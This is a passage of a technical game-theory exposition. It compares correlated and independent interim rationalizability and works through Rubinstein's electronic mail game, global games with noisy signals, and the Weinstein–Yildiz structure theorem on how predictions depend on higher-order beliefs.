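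Neither player learns anything about the state from their own type, but the two types together are informative because state A is twice as likely as state B when they match. Up survives IIR only if this link between the types and the state is strong enough. If the two favorable cases had a total probability of only 0.55, Up could earn at most 0.55 and IIR would still remove it.

Redundant types can also let betting survive elimination. Suppose each player again has types X and Y, and the players' types match exactly when the state is A. Player 1's type X can expect player 2 to bet if he is type X and decline if he is type Y, so betting is worth ½ to her. The textbook shows that betting survives with these types even when players form their plans in advance.

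### Why ICR depends only on the belief hierarchy

Dekel and colleagues prove, round by round, that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same ICR actions, even if they belong to different type descriptions.

A player's expected payoff depends on her conjecture only through the joint probabilities of θ and her rivals' actions. In round one, her rivals may do anything in any state, so only her first-order belief about θ limits these probabilities. In round two, each rival is limited to the actions that survived round one, which depend only on his first-order belief. The player's own surviving actions therefore depend only on her second-order belief, which is her joint belief about θ and her rivals' first-order beliefs. In the same way, the actions that survive round k depend only on beliefs up to order k.

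The main step is to transfer a conjecture from one type description to another. If a conjecture supports an action for a type in round k, we group the rivals' types by their beliefs up to order k − 1. For each group and each value of θ, we average the behavior that the conjecture predicts and assign this average to every type in the corresponding group of the other description.

The new conjecture gives the same joint probabilities to θ and the rivals' actions, so the same action is still a best reply. It also uses only remaining actions, because these are the same for all types in a group.

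In the game with the safe payoff, Row's type X conjectures that Column's type X plays Left and his type Y plays Right. We transfer this conjecture to the version with one type each by averaging over Column's two types. Column then plays Left with probability 2/3 in state A and 1/3 in state B, and Up again earns Row 2/3. ICR permits the averaged conjecture, but IIR does not, because Column's behavior now depends on the state, even though each of his original types played the same action in both states.

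### Computing one round

For a game with finitely many types, actions and parameter values, a computer can carry out a round of ICR by solving a separate linear problem for each type and action. The unknowns are the probabilities ν(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ), with one unknown for each combination in which all the rivals' actions still remain. They must satisfy three sets of conditions:

- No probability is negative.
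- For each t₋ᵢ and θ, the probabilities add up over the rivals' actions to p(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ).
- For each alternative action, the expected payoff from aᵢ is at least as high as the expected payoff from the alternative.

If some set of numbers meets all these conditions, the action survives the round. Otherwise the round removes it.

For player 1 in the betting game, let x be the probability that the state is A and her rival bets, and y the probability that the state is B and he bets. Each is between 0 and ½. The probabilities that he declines are then ½ − x in state A and ½ − y in state B. Betting is at least as good as declining if

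2x − (½ − x) − 4y − (½ − y) ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x − y ≥ 1/3. The values x = ½ and y = 0 satisfy this, so betting survives. IIR adds the requirement that x equals y, and then no solution exists.

When a player has only two actions, computing ICR doesn't require a linear solver. For each combination of rival types and parameter value, the analyst picks the remaining rival actions that most favor the action being tested over the other one. If the tested action still has a lower expected payoff than the other, no conjecture supports it.

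IIR also gives a linear problem when there are two players. With three or more, the conditions are not linear because they contain products of the rivals' unknown probabilities.

### Dominance and common belief in rationality

ICR gives the same result as iterated *interim dominance*. Each round of this procedure removes an action for a type if a single mixture has a higher expected payoff under every conjecture still permitted for that type. An action dominated in this way is never a best reply.

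For the converse, suppose an action is never a best reply, so that for each permitted conjecture some alternative does better, though the alternative may differ between conjectures. Expected payoffs are linear in both the mixture and the conjecture, and the permitted conjectures form a convex set, so the minimax theorem yields a single mixture that does better against all of them.

This test uses a type's beliefs about θ, so it can remove more actions than a test that requires dominance in every case. In the version of the bet where a player who bets alone loses 4, player 1 earns 2 by betting and 0 by declining if the state is A and the rival bets, so declining is not better in every case. But betting loses at least 1 on average under every permitted conjecture, so declining dominates it in the interim sense.

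Dekel and colleagues also prove that the ICR actions are exactly those consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality, provided that the type description is common belief. The proof resembles the one that matches surviving actions with Bayesian equilibria across all type descriptions. It splits each type into one version for each surviving action, and every version keeps the original type's beliefs about θ and the rivals' types.

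In the betting game, each player has a single type, with one version that bets and one that declines. Player 1's betting version expects player 2 to bet in state A and decline in state B. Player 2's betting version expects player 1 to decline in state A and bet in state B. The declining versions expect the other player to decline in both states. All four versions are rational and consider the two states equally likely.

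IIR also assumes that, given a rival's type, his action reveals nothing more about θ or the other rivals' actions, and that this is commonly believed. According to Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues, an analyst can state this assumption without referring to the types themselves if any two types of a player differ in their information or their belief hierarchies. The information and beliefs may concern matters that do not affect payoffs, such as a dream or a marketing report. If two types differ only in their labels, Battigalli and colleagues know of no way to express what it would mean for those types to act differently.

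### Whether to allow unexplained correlation

Dekel and colleagues argue for ICR by extending Robert Aumann's 1987 defense of correlated conjectures about several rivals in games with known payoffs. They treat the unknown state like another player. If player 1 does not know what leads player 2 to choose one surviving action over another, she has no obvious reason to consider that choice independent of the state. Her conjecture describes her own uncertainty, so an outside observer need not see any correlation in actual play.

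Correlation may also come from something the model leaves out. In the textbook's market example, a firm's output may depend on its marketing department's estimate of demand. A competitor who has not seen that estimate could reasonably expect higher output when demand is strong.

The opposing view is that the types should include any such source of correlation. Tang (2010), in *Interim Partially Correlated Rationalizability*, traces this view to Harsanyi, in whose models the state can affect a player's action only through his type. If a bet is settled by a coin toss that nobody can see or receive hints about, it is hard to justify the belief that a rival will bet only when he would lose, but ICR permits it.

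An analyst who takes Harsanyi's view needs to know more than the usual belief hierarchies. In 2006, Jeffrey Ely and Marcin Pęski worked out what else is needed in two-player games. As Tang explains, their hierarchy starts from what a player would believe about the state if she learned her rival's type. It includes the probability she assigns to each of these *conditional beliefs*, what she thinks her rival's corresponding beliefs are, and so on.

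This richer hierarchy separates the types that looked identical in the game with the safe payoff. When each player has one type, learning Column's type would leave Row's probability for state A at 1/2. In the two-type version, Row's type X thinks Column is equally likely to be type X or type Y. She would raise her probability for state A to 2/3 if she learned that he was type X and lower it to 1/3 if she learned that he was type Y. Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same IIR actions in every two-player game exactly when their richer hierarchies coincide.

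Tang uses an intermediate concept, *interim partially correlated rationalizability*, to extend this result to more players. It lets a player think that her rivals' actions are correlated with one another, but not that they are correlated with the state once all their types are given. With two players, it is the same as IIR.

The difference appears with three players, even when all payoffs are known. In an example of Tang's, the first two players want to match each other's choice of *a* or *b*. The third has three actions, each with a different condition for being paid:

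| Third player's action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **a** | 2, unless both others choose *b* |
| **b** | 2, unless both others choose *a* |
| **c** | 1 if the others match, otherwise 0 |

If the other two players choose independently, at least one of the events "both choose *a*" and "both choose *b*" has probability at most 1/4. The better of the third player's first two actions then earns at least 1.5, while *c* earns at most 1, so IIR removes *c*. But if she thinks the others both choose *a* with probability 1/2 and both choose *b* with probability 1/2, all three of her actions earn 1, and *c* survives under Tang's concept.

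Dekel and colleagues object that predictions from such an intermediate concept can depend on players who have no stake in the game. In the betting game with one type each, the concept removes betting. But if there is also a third player who knows the state, whose payoff never changes and whose action affects nobody, player 1 may think that player 2's action is correlated with the third player's action, and that the third player acts on the state. Betting then survives under the intermediate concept. IIR removes betting and ICR keeps it, with or without the extra player.

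Tang replies that this sensitivity makes the intermediate concept more general. Adding nature as a player who knows the state turns the concept into ICR, so the analyst can obtain either prediction by choosing whether to include nature. Tang also shows that a type's ICR actions are exactly those that survive under the intermediate concept for at least one type with the same ordinary belief hierarchy.

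That result suggests that an analyst who knows only what players believe about payoffs and about one another's beliefs can rely on ICR. Any action it removes stays eliminated under IIR and Tang's concept, even if someone later adds redundant types. If the analyst is confident that the types already include everything on which rivals might act, one of the narrower concepts may give a sharper prediction.

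ICR and IIR often give the same result. They coincide in two-player games where the players' combined information would reveal θ, because once both types are given, θ is no longer uncertain and actions cannot be correlated with it. Dekel and colleagues add that the two also coincide in games with strategic complements and whenever ICR leaves a single outcome.

### Correlated plans close the timing gap

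Correlation also explains the difference between planning in advance and deciding later. Ordinary ex ante elimination requires a player to treat her rivals' plans as independent of the state and of everyone's types, including her own. Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues drop this requirement. In *ex ante correlated rationalizability*, a player's conjecture is a joint distribution over the state, all the types and the rivals' plans. It must match her prior about the state and the types, and it may give positive probability only to rival plans that have not been eliminated.

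In the game where Row's payoff does not depend on the state, suppose she considers the two states equally likely. She may now give probability ½ to "the state is A and Column chooses Left" and ½ to "the state is B and Column chooses Right". Her best plan is Top in A and Bottom in B, which earns her 3 in both cases. If Column expects this plan, Left is his best reply. Left and all of Row's plans therefore survive, as they do in type-by-type elimination.

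| Version | Row's payoff ignores the state | Betting game, one type each |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, independent | Bottom in both states; Right | Decline |
| Interim, independent (IIR) | everything | Decline |
| Interim, correlated (ICR) | everything | everything |
| Ex ante, correlated | everything | everything |

Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a plan survives the correlated ex ante version exactly when each action in it survives ICR for the corresponding type. A player can split a conjecture formed in advance into one for each of her types by conditioning on that type. Conversely, she can combine the types' separate conjectures into a single one, weighted by the types' prior probabilities. She could not combine them this way if she had to treat her rivals' plans as independent of her own type.

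The paper concludes that the gap does not come from treating a player's types as different people. A Row who plans in advance is one person with one conjecture, yet she can still expect Left in A and Right in B if she is allowed to believe that Column's action is correlated with the state. ICR and IIR differ on whether to allow this belief.

### Infinitely many types and very large games

With infinitely many types, elimination may continue forever. An action might survive every round because a different conjecture supports it each time, even though no conjecture over the actions that survive all rounds supports it. The analyst would then have to resume eliminating after infinitely many rounds.

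Dekel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under ICR if there are finitely many players, actions and parameter values. A type's expected payoffs depend only on the joint probabilities of θ and the rivals' actions, which form a finite list of numbers. The lists that support an action in successive rounds therefore have a convergent subsequence, whose limit supports the action using only rival actions that survive every round.

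They also show that the surviving sets vary regularly enough with the types for players to assign probabilities to them. ICR still depends only on belief hierarchies, so an analyst can work with the *universal type space*, a single type space that contains every possible hierarchy.

Balbus and colleagues describe a market with a very large number of participants by the distribution of their characteristics, such as costs, because listing each player's beliefs about every other player is impractical. A state of the world determines the payoff parameter and the joint distribution of characteristics and beliefs. Each player needs to form a conjecture only about the state and the overall distribution of actions.

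In each round, the analyst first finds every distribution of actions that could arise in each state if all players took only their remaining actions. Then, for each combination of characteristics and beliefs, the analyst keeps the actions that are best replies to some conjecture over the states and these distributions.

Correlation arises because a player may expect a different distribution of actions in each state. For example, an investor may expect most others to invest if a boom is coming and few to invest if a slump is coming, even if none of them has any information about which it will be. The independence condition behind IIR fits this framework less naturally, because the model does not describe how individual players' beliefs are correlated.

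Balbus and colleagues prove that the surviving set is again the largest one from which another round removes nothing, if payoffs are continuous and the action sets are closed and bounded. The model can include a few large players, such as a central bank, but it must then specify what each one believes about its own beliefs.

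## How a few types with a dominant action settle the choice of all others

In the search game, elimination stalled because neither trader could rule out that the other would make no effort. Elimination can get much further if some types have a strictly dominant action, even when everyone considers those types unlikely. A type who may be facing one of them has to allow for that action, which can leave her with only one sensible choice. Types who may be facing her then have to allow for her choice, and this can continue until every type has a single action left.

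The games below have strategic complements, so ICR and IIR give the same result and we need not choose between them.

### Two players who confirm every message

In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein published the *electronic mail game*, in which two players try to coordinate through an unreliable connection. The state is good or bad, and each player chooses Safe or Risky. The payoffs below follow his, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2.

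| | Bad: Safe | Bad: Risky | Good: Safe | Good: Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Risky** | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the bad state, Safe is only *weakly* dominant. It earns more than Risky if the other player chooses Safe, but both actions earn 0 if the other player chooses Risky. A player who is certain that the other will choose Risky has no reason to avoid Risky. If every type chooses Risky, each is playing a best reply, so elimination never starts. Balbus and colleagues describe an attack by a very large group in which, likewise, everyone attacking the risky target is an equilibrium even in the state that favors the safe one.

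Rubinstein's theorem covers only equilibria in which the informed player chooses Safe in the bad state. To use elimination instead, we change one cell of the payoff table so that each player loses 2 if both choose Risky in the bad state. This makes Safe strictly dominant in that state.

The bad state has probability 0.51. Only Row knows the state. If the state is good, Row's computer sends Column a message, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and a loss ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent, so this number is the player's type.

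Row's type 0 knows that the state is bad, so round one removes Risky for her. Column's type 0 has received no message, so either the state is bad (probability 0.51) or it is good and the first message was lost (probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses the same prior.) He is therefore 99% sure that the state is bad. Whatever Row does, Risky earns him at most −1.97 on average and Safe earns at least 0, so round one removes Risky for him too.

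Row's type 1 knows that the state is good, but she has had no answer to her message. Perhaps it went missing, which had probability 0.01. Or it arrived and Column's answer went missing, which had probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 0.5025. If it is correct, Column is type 0 and chooses Safe. Risky therefore earns her at most

0.4975 · 1 − 0.5025 · 2 ≈ −0.51,

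while Safe earns 0, so round two removes Risky.

Column's type 1 received a message and answered it, but heard nothing more. Either his answer was lost and Row is type 1, or it arrived and her next message was lost. The odds of these two cases are the same as before, and he now knows that Row's type 1 chooses Safe, so round three eliminates Risky for him. The same argument applies to every later type.

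| Type | Last thing the player knows | Round that removes Risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | The state is bad | 1 |
| **Column 0** | No message has arrived | 1 |
| **Row 1** | No answer to her first message | 2 |
| **Column 1** | No answer to his first message | 3 |
| **Row 2** | No answer to her second message | 4 |
| **Column 2** | No answer to his second message | 5 |

In the good state, the computers send about a hundred messages on average before one is lost. Both players then know that the state is good, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still choose Safe and earn nothing, though each would earn 1 if both chose Risky. If the good state were common knowledge, both actions would survive iterated elimination.

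A more reliable connection would not stop Risky from being eliminated. If messages go missing with probability ε, a player who hears nothing gives probability 1/(2 − ε) to her own last message having failed, which is above 1/2 for every ε. Risky would survive for both players if Row's computer sent one message and Column's never answered. Row could then be 99% sure that Column had received the message, and if he chose Risky on receiving it, Risky would earn her 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. Automatic answers prevent this because a player who gets no answer thinks her last message was probably lost.

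Elimination also depends on the size of the loss from choosing Risky alone. If that loss were only 1/2, Row's type 1 could still expect a payoff of about 0.25 from Risky when it believes Column's type 1 will choose Risky too. Elimination would then stop after round one.

Gossner and Veiel (2026) use a version of this game in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* to show that an analyst cannot simply summarize each type by its final prediction. All types end with the same action, but each elimination depends on an earlier one for a neighboring type. Merging types that share a prediction breaks this chain, so more actions may survive.

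The result does not depend on Rubinstein's exact protocol. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, shows that it holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all at once. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026), a similar chain spreads through a network, with the distance between people replacing the number of messages.

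### An investment game with noisy signals

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) study chains that start from measurement errors instead of lost messages. In a *global game*, chance draws the payoffs from a wide range of possibilities and each player observes them with some noise. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through the following example from Carlsson and van Damme.

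Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 otherwise. A player who does not invest gets 0. If θ were common knowledge, investing would be dominant when θ is above 1, and not investing would be dominant when θ is below 0. For θ between 0 and 1, there would be one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does, and elimination would remove neither action.

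Instead, each player sees a signal x, which is θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The two errors are independent. The prior is *flat*, meaning that all values of θ are equally likely before the signals arrive. No probability distribution is uniform over the whole number line, but players' beliefs after seeing a signal are well defined. They are close to what players would believe if their signals were far more precise than their prior information.

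A player with signal x expects both θ and the other player's signal to be x on average. Given x, the other player's signal has a larger standard deviation than θ, s = √2 · σ, because both players' errors contribute to the difference between the signals.

A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose money by investing, even if the other player is certain to invest, so the first round of elimination removes investing for her. The same round removes staying out for a player with a signal above 1, who expects to gain by investing even if she invests alone.

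Now take a player with a signal slightly above 0. The most favorable conjecture she can still hold is that the other player invests at every signal above 0. In general, if he invests exactly when his signal is above some cutoff k, investing earns her

x − Φ((k − x)/s)

on average, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. She expects x from joint investment, and loses 1 whenever his signal is below k.

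Let s be 0.25. With k = 0 and a signal of 0.1, there is a 34% chance that the other player's signal is below 0, so she can expect at most 0.1 − 0.34 = −0.24 and does not invest. With a signal of 0.3, the chance is only 12%, and investing may pay. The new cutoff b is the signal at which the most favorable conjecture makes her indifferent:

b = Φ((k − b)/s).

This equation has one solution, because the left side rises with b and the right side falls. For k = 0, the solution is about 0.21. In round three, the other player does not invest below 0.21, so we solve the equation again with k = 0.21 and get 0.32.

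The upper cutoff falls in the same way. In round two, the conjecture least favorable to investing is that the other player invests only at signals above 1. Even then, a player with a signal above 0.79 gains by investing.

| After round | Never invest below | Always invest above |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| **3** | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| **4** | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| **5** | 0.43 | 0.57 |
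| **6** | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| **Limit** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lower cutoff stops rising only when the new cutoff equals the old one. Setting b = k in the equation gives k = Φ(0) = 1/2. The upper cutoff also stops at 1/2, so a player invests if her signal is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below.

### Why very small noise is enough

The standard deviation s drops out when b equals k, so the limit is 1/2 for any positive amount of noise. A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff considers the other player's signal equally likely to be above or below it, however much the two signals typically differ.

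The size of the noise affects only how quickly the cutoffs approach 1/2. With s = 0.05, a player with a signal of 0.1 is almost sure that the other player's signal is above 0, so round two raises the lower cutoff only to 0.07 and round three to 0.13. The cutoffs take about 20 rounds to come within 0.05 of 1/2, compared with six when s is 0.25.

Without noise, the chain cannot start. A player who sees θ = 0.1 knows that the other sees 0.1 as well, and no type with a dominant action enters their reasoning at any level. Both actions therefore survive for every θ between 0 and 1, whereas even the slightest noise leaves only one at almost every signal.

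Investing together is better for both players whenever θ is above 0, but they may still not invest. If θ is 0.4 and the noise is tiny, neither invests, even though both are practically certain that investing together would earn each of them about 0.4.

Carlsson and van Damme's general theorem covers two-player, two-action games, including those where the players' payoffs differ. If the underlying game has two strict equilibria, iterated elimination selects the *risk-dominant* one as the noise vanishes. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to take either action. In the investment game, investing against such a rival is worth θ − 1/2, so the cutoff is 1/2. In the electronic mail game, Safe is risk-dominant because a loss of 2 outweighs a gain of 1.

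### Beliefs about one's rank

The calculation used normal errors, but Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) give a more general condition for the result in *Common belief foundations of global games*. A player's *rank belief* is the probability she gives to her own payoff parameter being higher than her opponent's. They prove that only one action is rationalizable whenever there is approximate common certainty of the players' rank beliefs, and argue that this explains the results for particular kinds of noise.

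In a simplified version of the investment game, each player i knows her own parameter θᵢ, and it is common certainty that every type gives probability 1/2 to having the higher parameter. Let k be the lowest parameter at which investing survives for either player. A player with parameter k knows that the other invests only if his parameter is at least k. Ignoring ties, she gives probability at most 1/2 to his investing, so investing earns her at most k − 1/2. Investing can therefore survive at k only if k is at least 1/2. By the same reasoning, staying out cannot survive above 1/2.

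This argument does not use signals, errors or their size. Small, normally distributed errors are one way to produce these rank beliefs, since a player can infer almost nothing from her own signal about whether it is the higher one.

Morris and Shin extend the idea to a very large number of investors. Investing pays θ − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. For a player with signal x, the share of the others with higher signals is Φ((θ − x)/σ). Under the flat prior, (θ − x)/σ has a standard normal distribution given her signal, so every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A player whose signal is at the cutoff therefore expects half the others to invest, and the cutoff is again 1/2.

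The same method works for other payoffs. In a model of debt from Morris and Shin, each lender can withdraw and keep collateral worth c, or leave her money in a project that pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project fails if the share of lenders who withdraw exceeds θ/z, where z measures how much withdrawals hurt it. A lender at the cutoff considers all shares equally likely, so for her the project succeeds with probability θ/z. She is indifferent if θ/z = c, so when signals are very precise, the project fails whenever θ is below zc.

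With z = 10, raising the collateral from 0.5 to 0.6 raises this threshold from 5 to 6. Better collateral gives lenders more if the project fails, but it also makes them more likely to withdraw, so the project fails more often. If θ were common knowledge, an analyst would have to guess which equilibrium the lenders would reach before calculating this effect. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, recommend global games to financial policymakers for similar questions, such as whether emergency lending or disclosure rules would make a crisis less likely.

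### More than two actions

In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the result to any number of players and actions. They assume strategic complements and a one-dimensional θ that makes higher actions more attractive. As the noise vanishes, only one strategy for each player survives. But which one survives may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, so an analyst who knows the payoffs but not that distribution may be unable to identify it.

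If the noise can affect every entry in the payoff matrix separately, even uniqueness can fail. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, shows that for two players with more than two actions and symmetric noise, uniqueness in the limit requires a further condition on the payoffs. It concerns a *potential*, a single score for each combination of actions that rises whenever one player switches to her advantage. No such score exists if a series of advantageous switches can form a cycle, leading back to the starting point. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes Veiel's condition for a common class of games as the absence of certain cycles.

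### How much depends on the extreme types

A skeptic may find it odd that types with signals below 0 or above 1 should determine the choice of a player whose signal is 0.4. If the noise is tiny, that player is practically certain that nobody has a signal that extreme. The prediction seems to depend on cases that the analyst added to the model and that almost never occur.

The extreme types can be unlikely, because each type's choice depends only on what nearby types do. A player at 0.4 stays out because players slightly below 0.4 would stay out, and they stay out because of players slightly below them. Removing the extreme types from the model would require the strong assumption that everyone is certain, and certain that everyone else is certain, that no one could ever have a dominant action.

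The analyst has to justify the dominant action at each extreme separately. If investing were never dominant, even at very high θ, the lower cutoff would rise to about 1/2, but the upper one would not fall. Both actions would then survive at every signal above 1/2. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs, it is easy to see why depositors would withdraw from a bank with terrible investments whatever the others did. It takes an extra assumption to make them all wait when the investments are excellent, though Morris and Shin think several economic stories could support it.

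The cutoff of 1/2 depends on the rank beliefs that small independent errors produce. Other small departures from common knowledge can select any action that survives elimination in the original game.

### When public information is precise

So far the players had almost no shared information about θ. Suppose instead that before seeing their private signals, they all know that θ is normally distributed around a public signal y with standard deviation τ. This could be an official forecast, for example. Each player combines the two sources into an expectation

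(σ²y + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²),

which gives more weight to whichever signal is more precise. Morris and Shin show that players can use a cutoff κ for this expectation in equilibrium if

κ = Φ(√γ · (κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

The right side is the probability that a player at the cutoff assigns to the other player being below it. With a flat prior this was always 1/2, but now it depends on the public signal. A player whose expectation is well above y must have seen an unusually high private signal, so she expects the other player's signal to be lower than hers. If her expectation is below y, she expects the other player's signal to be higher.

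When γ is at most 2π, about 6.3, the equation has one solution and only one strategy survives elimination. For larger γ, it has several solutions for some values of y. In the earlier example with s = 0.25, σ is about 0.18, and uniqueness is guaranteed only if τ is at least about 0.23. With τ = 0.2 and a public signal of 1/2, the possible cutoffs are 0.06, 0.50 and 0.94. A player with an expectation of 0.1 may invest because she thinks the other player's expectation is probably closer to 1/2 and that the other will invest too. If she thinks the other's cutoff is 0.94, she stays out. Elimination leaves both actions for every expectation between 0.06 and 0.94.

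Making the private signals more precise restores uniqueness if the public signal stays the same. But halving both standard deviations makes σ²/τ⁴ four times as large, so private information has to improve much faster than public information to keep the prediction unique.

Even when there is only one cutoff, the public signal can affect behavior far more than it affects estimates of θ. Suppose both signals become more and more precise while σ² stays equal to 10τ⁴, so that γ approaches 5. The players then give the public signal almost no weight when they estimate θ. Yet the expectation of θ above which they invest is about 0.90 if y is 1/3 and about 0.10 if y is 2/3. When the public signal is low, each player thinks that the other has probably seen slightly worse news, which is enough to discourage both from investing.

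Morris and Shin suggest that this could explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news. They also cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, where advertisers pay an exceptionally high price per viewer. Chwe found that the companies willing to pay extra for large audiences sell products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers and beer, rather than products such as batteries.

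Market prices raise a harder problem, because they are public signals that the players themselves produce. An earlier version of the paper by Morris, Shin and Yildiz, also titled *Common belief foundations of global games*, lists this among the main criticisms of global games. In *Crises and Prices* (2006), George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning argued that when traders' private information becomes more precise, the price reflects it and becomes a more precise public signal, and that this can happen fast enough for several equilibria to return. Reducing the private noise then has the opposite effect from the one in Carlsson and van Damme's theorem.

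Observing each other's actions can have the same effect. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Kuhle and Grafenhofer, 2019) studies players who receive noisy signals about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. The players can coordinate on several equilibria if the signals about actions are precise, but there is a unique equilibrium, as in a standard global game, if those signals are poor.

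The criticism narrows where the theory applies but doesn't refute it. A unique prediction is plausible when lenders decide quickly and see little of what others do, but much less plausible when they can all watch an informative price. In practice, it may be hard to say what the "signals" are or how precise they are. Conditions on rank beliefs help because the analyst can ask directly whether a lender on the verge of withdrawing thinks she is more or less pessimistic than the others.

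### Whether players need to reason through every round

With very small noise, the cutoffs need many rounds to approach 1/2, and few people would carry out twenty layers of reasoning about each other. With more noise, the cutoffs approach 1/2 in fewer rounds. In the example, four rounds reduce the range of signals at which both actions survive from a width of 1 to 0.22 when s = 0.25, but only to about 0.65 when s = 0.05.

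Morris and Shin point out that players can reach the same choice without any of these rounds, by following a simple rule:

1. Estimate θ from the signal.
2. Treat every possible share of the others investing as equally likely.
3. Choose the action with the higher expected payoff.

Under the belief in step two, investing is worth x − 1/2, so the player invests exactly when her signal is above 1/2. That belief is wrong when her signal is away from the cutoff. For example, with s = 0.25 and a signal of 0.9, she should expect about 95% of the others to invest, not half. The mistake does not affect her choice, because investing is better under both beliefs.

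Morris and Shin present the rule as a shortcut for finding the outcome, not as a description of how rational players think. Whether people in laboratories choose this way is a separate question. The rule works only when public information is weak. In the example where a public signal of 1/3 raises the cutoff to 0.90, a player who followed the rule would invest at an expectation of 0.6, but one who had reasoned through all the rounds would stay out.

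## How much the answer depends on beliefs about beliefs

In the electronic mail game, two players can exchange a hundred messages and still choose Safe, because of doubts that appear only far up their belief hierarchies. An analyst could hardly detect such doubts, because a survey might reveal what firms believe about demand, and perhaps what they think their competitors believe, but nobody measures tenth-order beliefs.

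Dekel and colleagues proved that the actions surviving round k of ICR depend only on beliefs up to order k, so an analyst who knows a type's first k orders of beliefs can carry out k rounds exactly. If only one action survives for that type, its higher-order beliefs can't change the result. If several survive, later rounds may remove some of them, and the analyst cannot tell which without knowing more of the type's beliefs.

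Small errors in measuring beliefs do limited harm. With finitely many actions, any action eliminated for a given type is also eliminated for all types close enough to it. But actions that survive for the given type may be eliminated for these nearby types.

### Chains that start from different types

In the investment game, investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. Both actions survive iterated elimination if it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4.

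Consider a chain of types in which type 0 thinks it is common knowledge that θ is 1.2, so investing is dominant for her. Type 1 is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is type 0. She expects him to invest, so investing earns her 0.4 and is her only surviving action. Each later type k is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is type k − 1, so she invests for the same reason. Yet the first k orders of type k's beliefs are the same as those of a player for whom θ = 0.4 is common knowledge.

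If type 0 instead thinks it is common knowledge that θ is −0.4, every type in the chain stays out. An analyst who had checked 99 orders of beliefs could not tell the two chains apart.

The result does not require players to be wrong about each other, as they are in these chains. Weinstein and Yildiz obtained it with a common prior in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), using two versions of the electronic mail game. In one version θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2, and in the other 0.4 or −0.4. Only player 1 sees θ. The players' computers exchange messages if θ is 0.4, and each message has an even chance of being lost.

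A player who hears nothing more assigns probability 2/3 to the other player being one step earlier in the chain. In the first version, the earlier type invests, so a player who knows that θ is 0.4 expects to earn at least 0.4 − 1/3 ≈ 0.07 by investing. In the second version, the earlier type stays out, so the same player expects to earn at most 0.4 − 2/3 ≈ −0.27 by investing.

### The structure theorem

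Weinstein and Yildiz extended this result to all games with finitely many players and actions that satisfy a *richness* assumption. This assumption requires that, for each action of each player, some possible value of θ makes that action strictly better than all the player's other actions, whatever her rivals do.

The theorem applies to any action that survives ICR for a type from a finite model. There is then a sequence of types whose beliefs converge to that type's beliefs at every order, and the action is the only one that survives ICR for each type in the sequence. Each of these types comes from a finite model, and the models can have a common prior.

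The theorem also applies to combinations of actions, including those that are not equilibria. One such combination in the concert game is Rowena going to the Bach concert and Colin to the Stravinsky concert. If the richness assumption holds, these are the only surviving choices for some types very close to common knowledge of the payoffs, so those types go to different concerts even in a Bayesian equilibrium.

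The proof has two steps. If the chosen action only ties with another as a best reply, the first step assigns a tiny probability to the value of θ that makes the chosen action dominant. This breaks the tie and barely changes the type's beliefs.

The second step generalizes the chain. Suppose that, for each rival type and each action it might take, we have already built a substitute type that has the same first k − 1 orders of beliefs and for which only that action survives. The conjecture that supports our player's chosen action assigns probabilities to combinations of θ, rival types and rival actions. We build a new type for our player that assigns the same probabilities to combinations of θ and the corresponding substitutes.

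The player's first k orders of beliefs stay the same, because the substitutes match the original rivals up to order k − 1. But she can no longer choose among conjectures about behavior, because each rival type she may face has only one action left. Her chosen action is the unique best reply, so only it survives. The induction begins with types for whom an action is dominant, which richness guarantees exist.

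It follows that types with a single surviving action are *open and dense* among all belief hierarchies. Every type has such types arbitrarily close to it, and the prediction for a type with one surviving action stays the same after any small enough change in its beliefs. A finite type with several surviving actions lies on the boundary of several regions, one for each of those actions, in which only that action survives. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this does not make types with several surviving actions improbable.

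A second consequence concerns *refinements*, which are rules for choosing among the surviving outcomes. An analyst might predict that both players invest at θ = 0.4 because both would gain, or that neither does because staying out is risk-dominant. Weinstein and Yildiz call a prediction *robust* if it still holds in every model whose beliefs are close enough to the original ones up to some finite order. Neither prediction is robust, because each fails in one of the two chains. In general, a refinement's prediction is robust only if it holds for all rationalizable strategies, and then the analyst doesn't need the refinement to make it.

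### Must every action be dominant somewhere?

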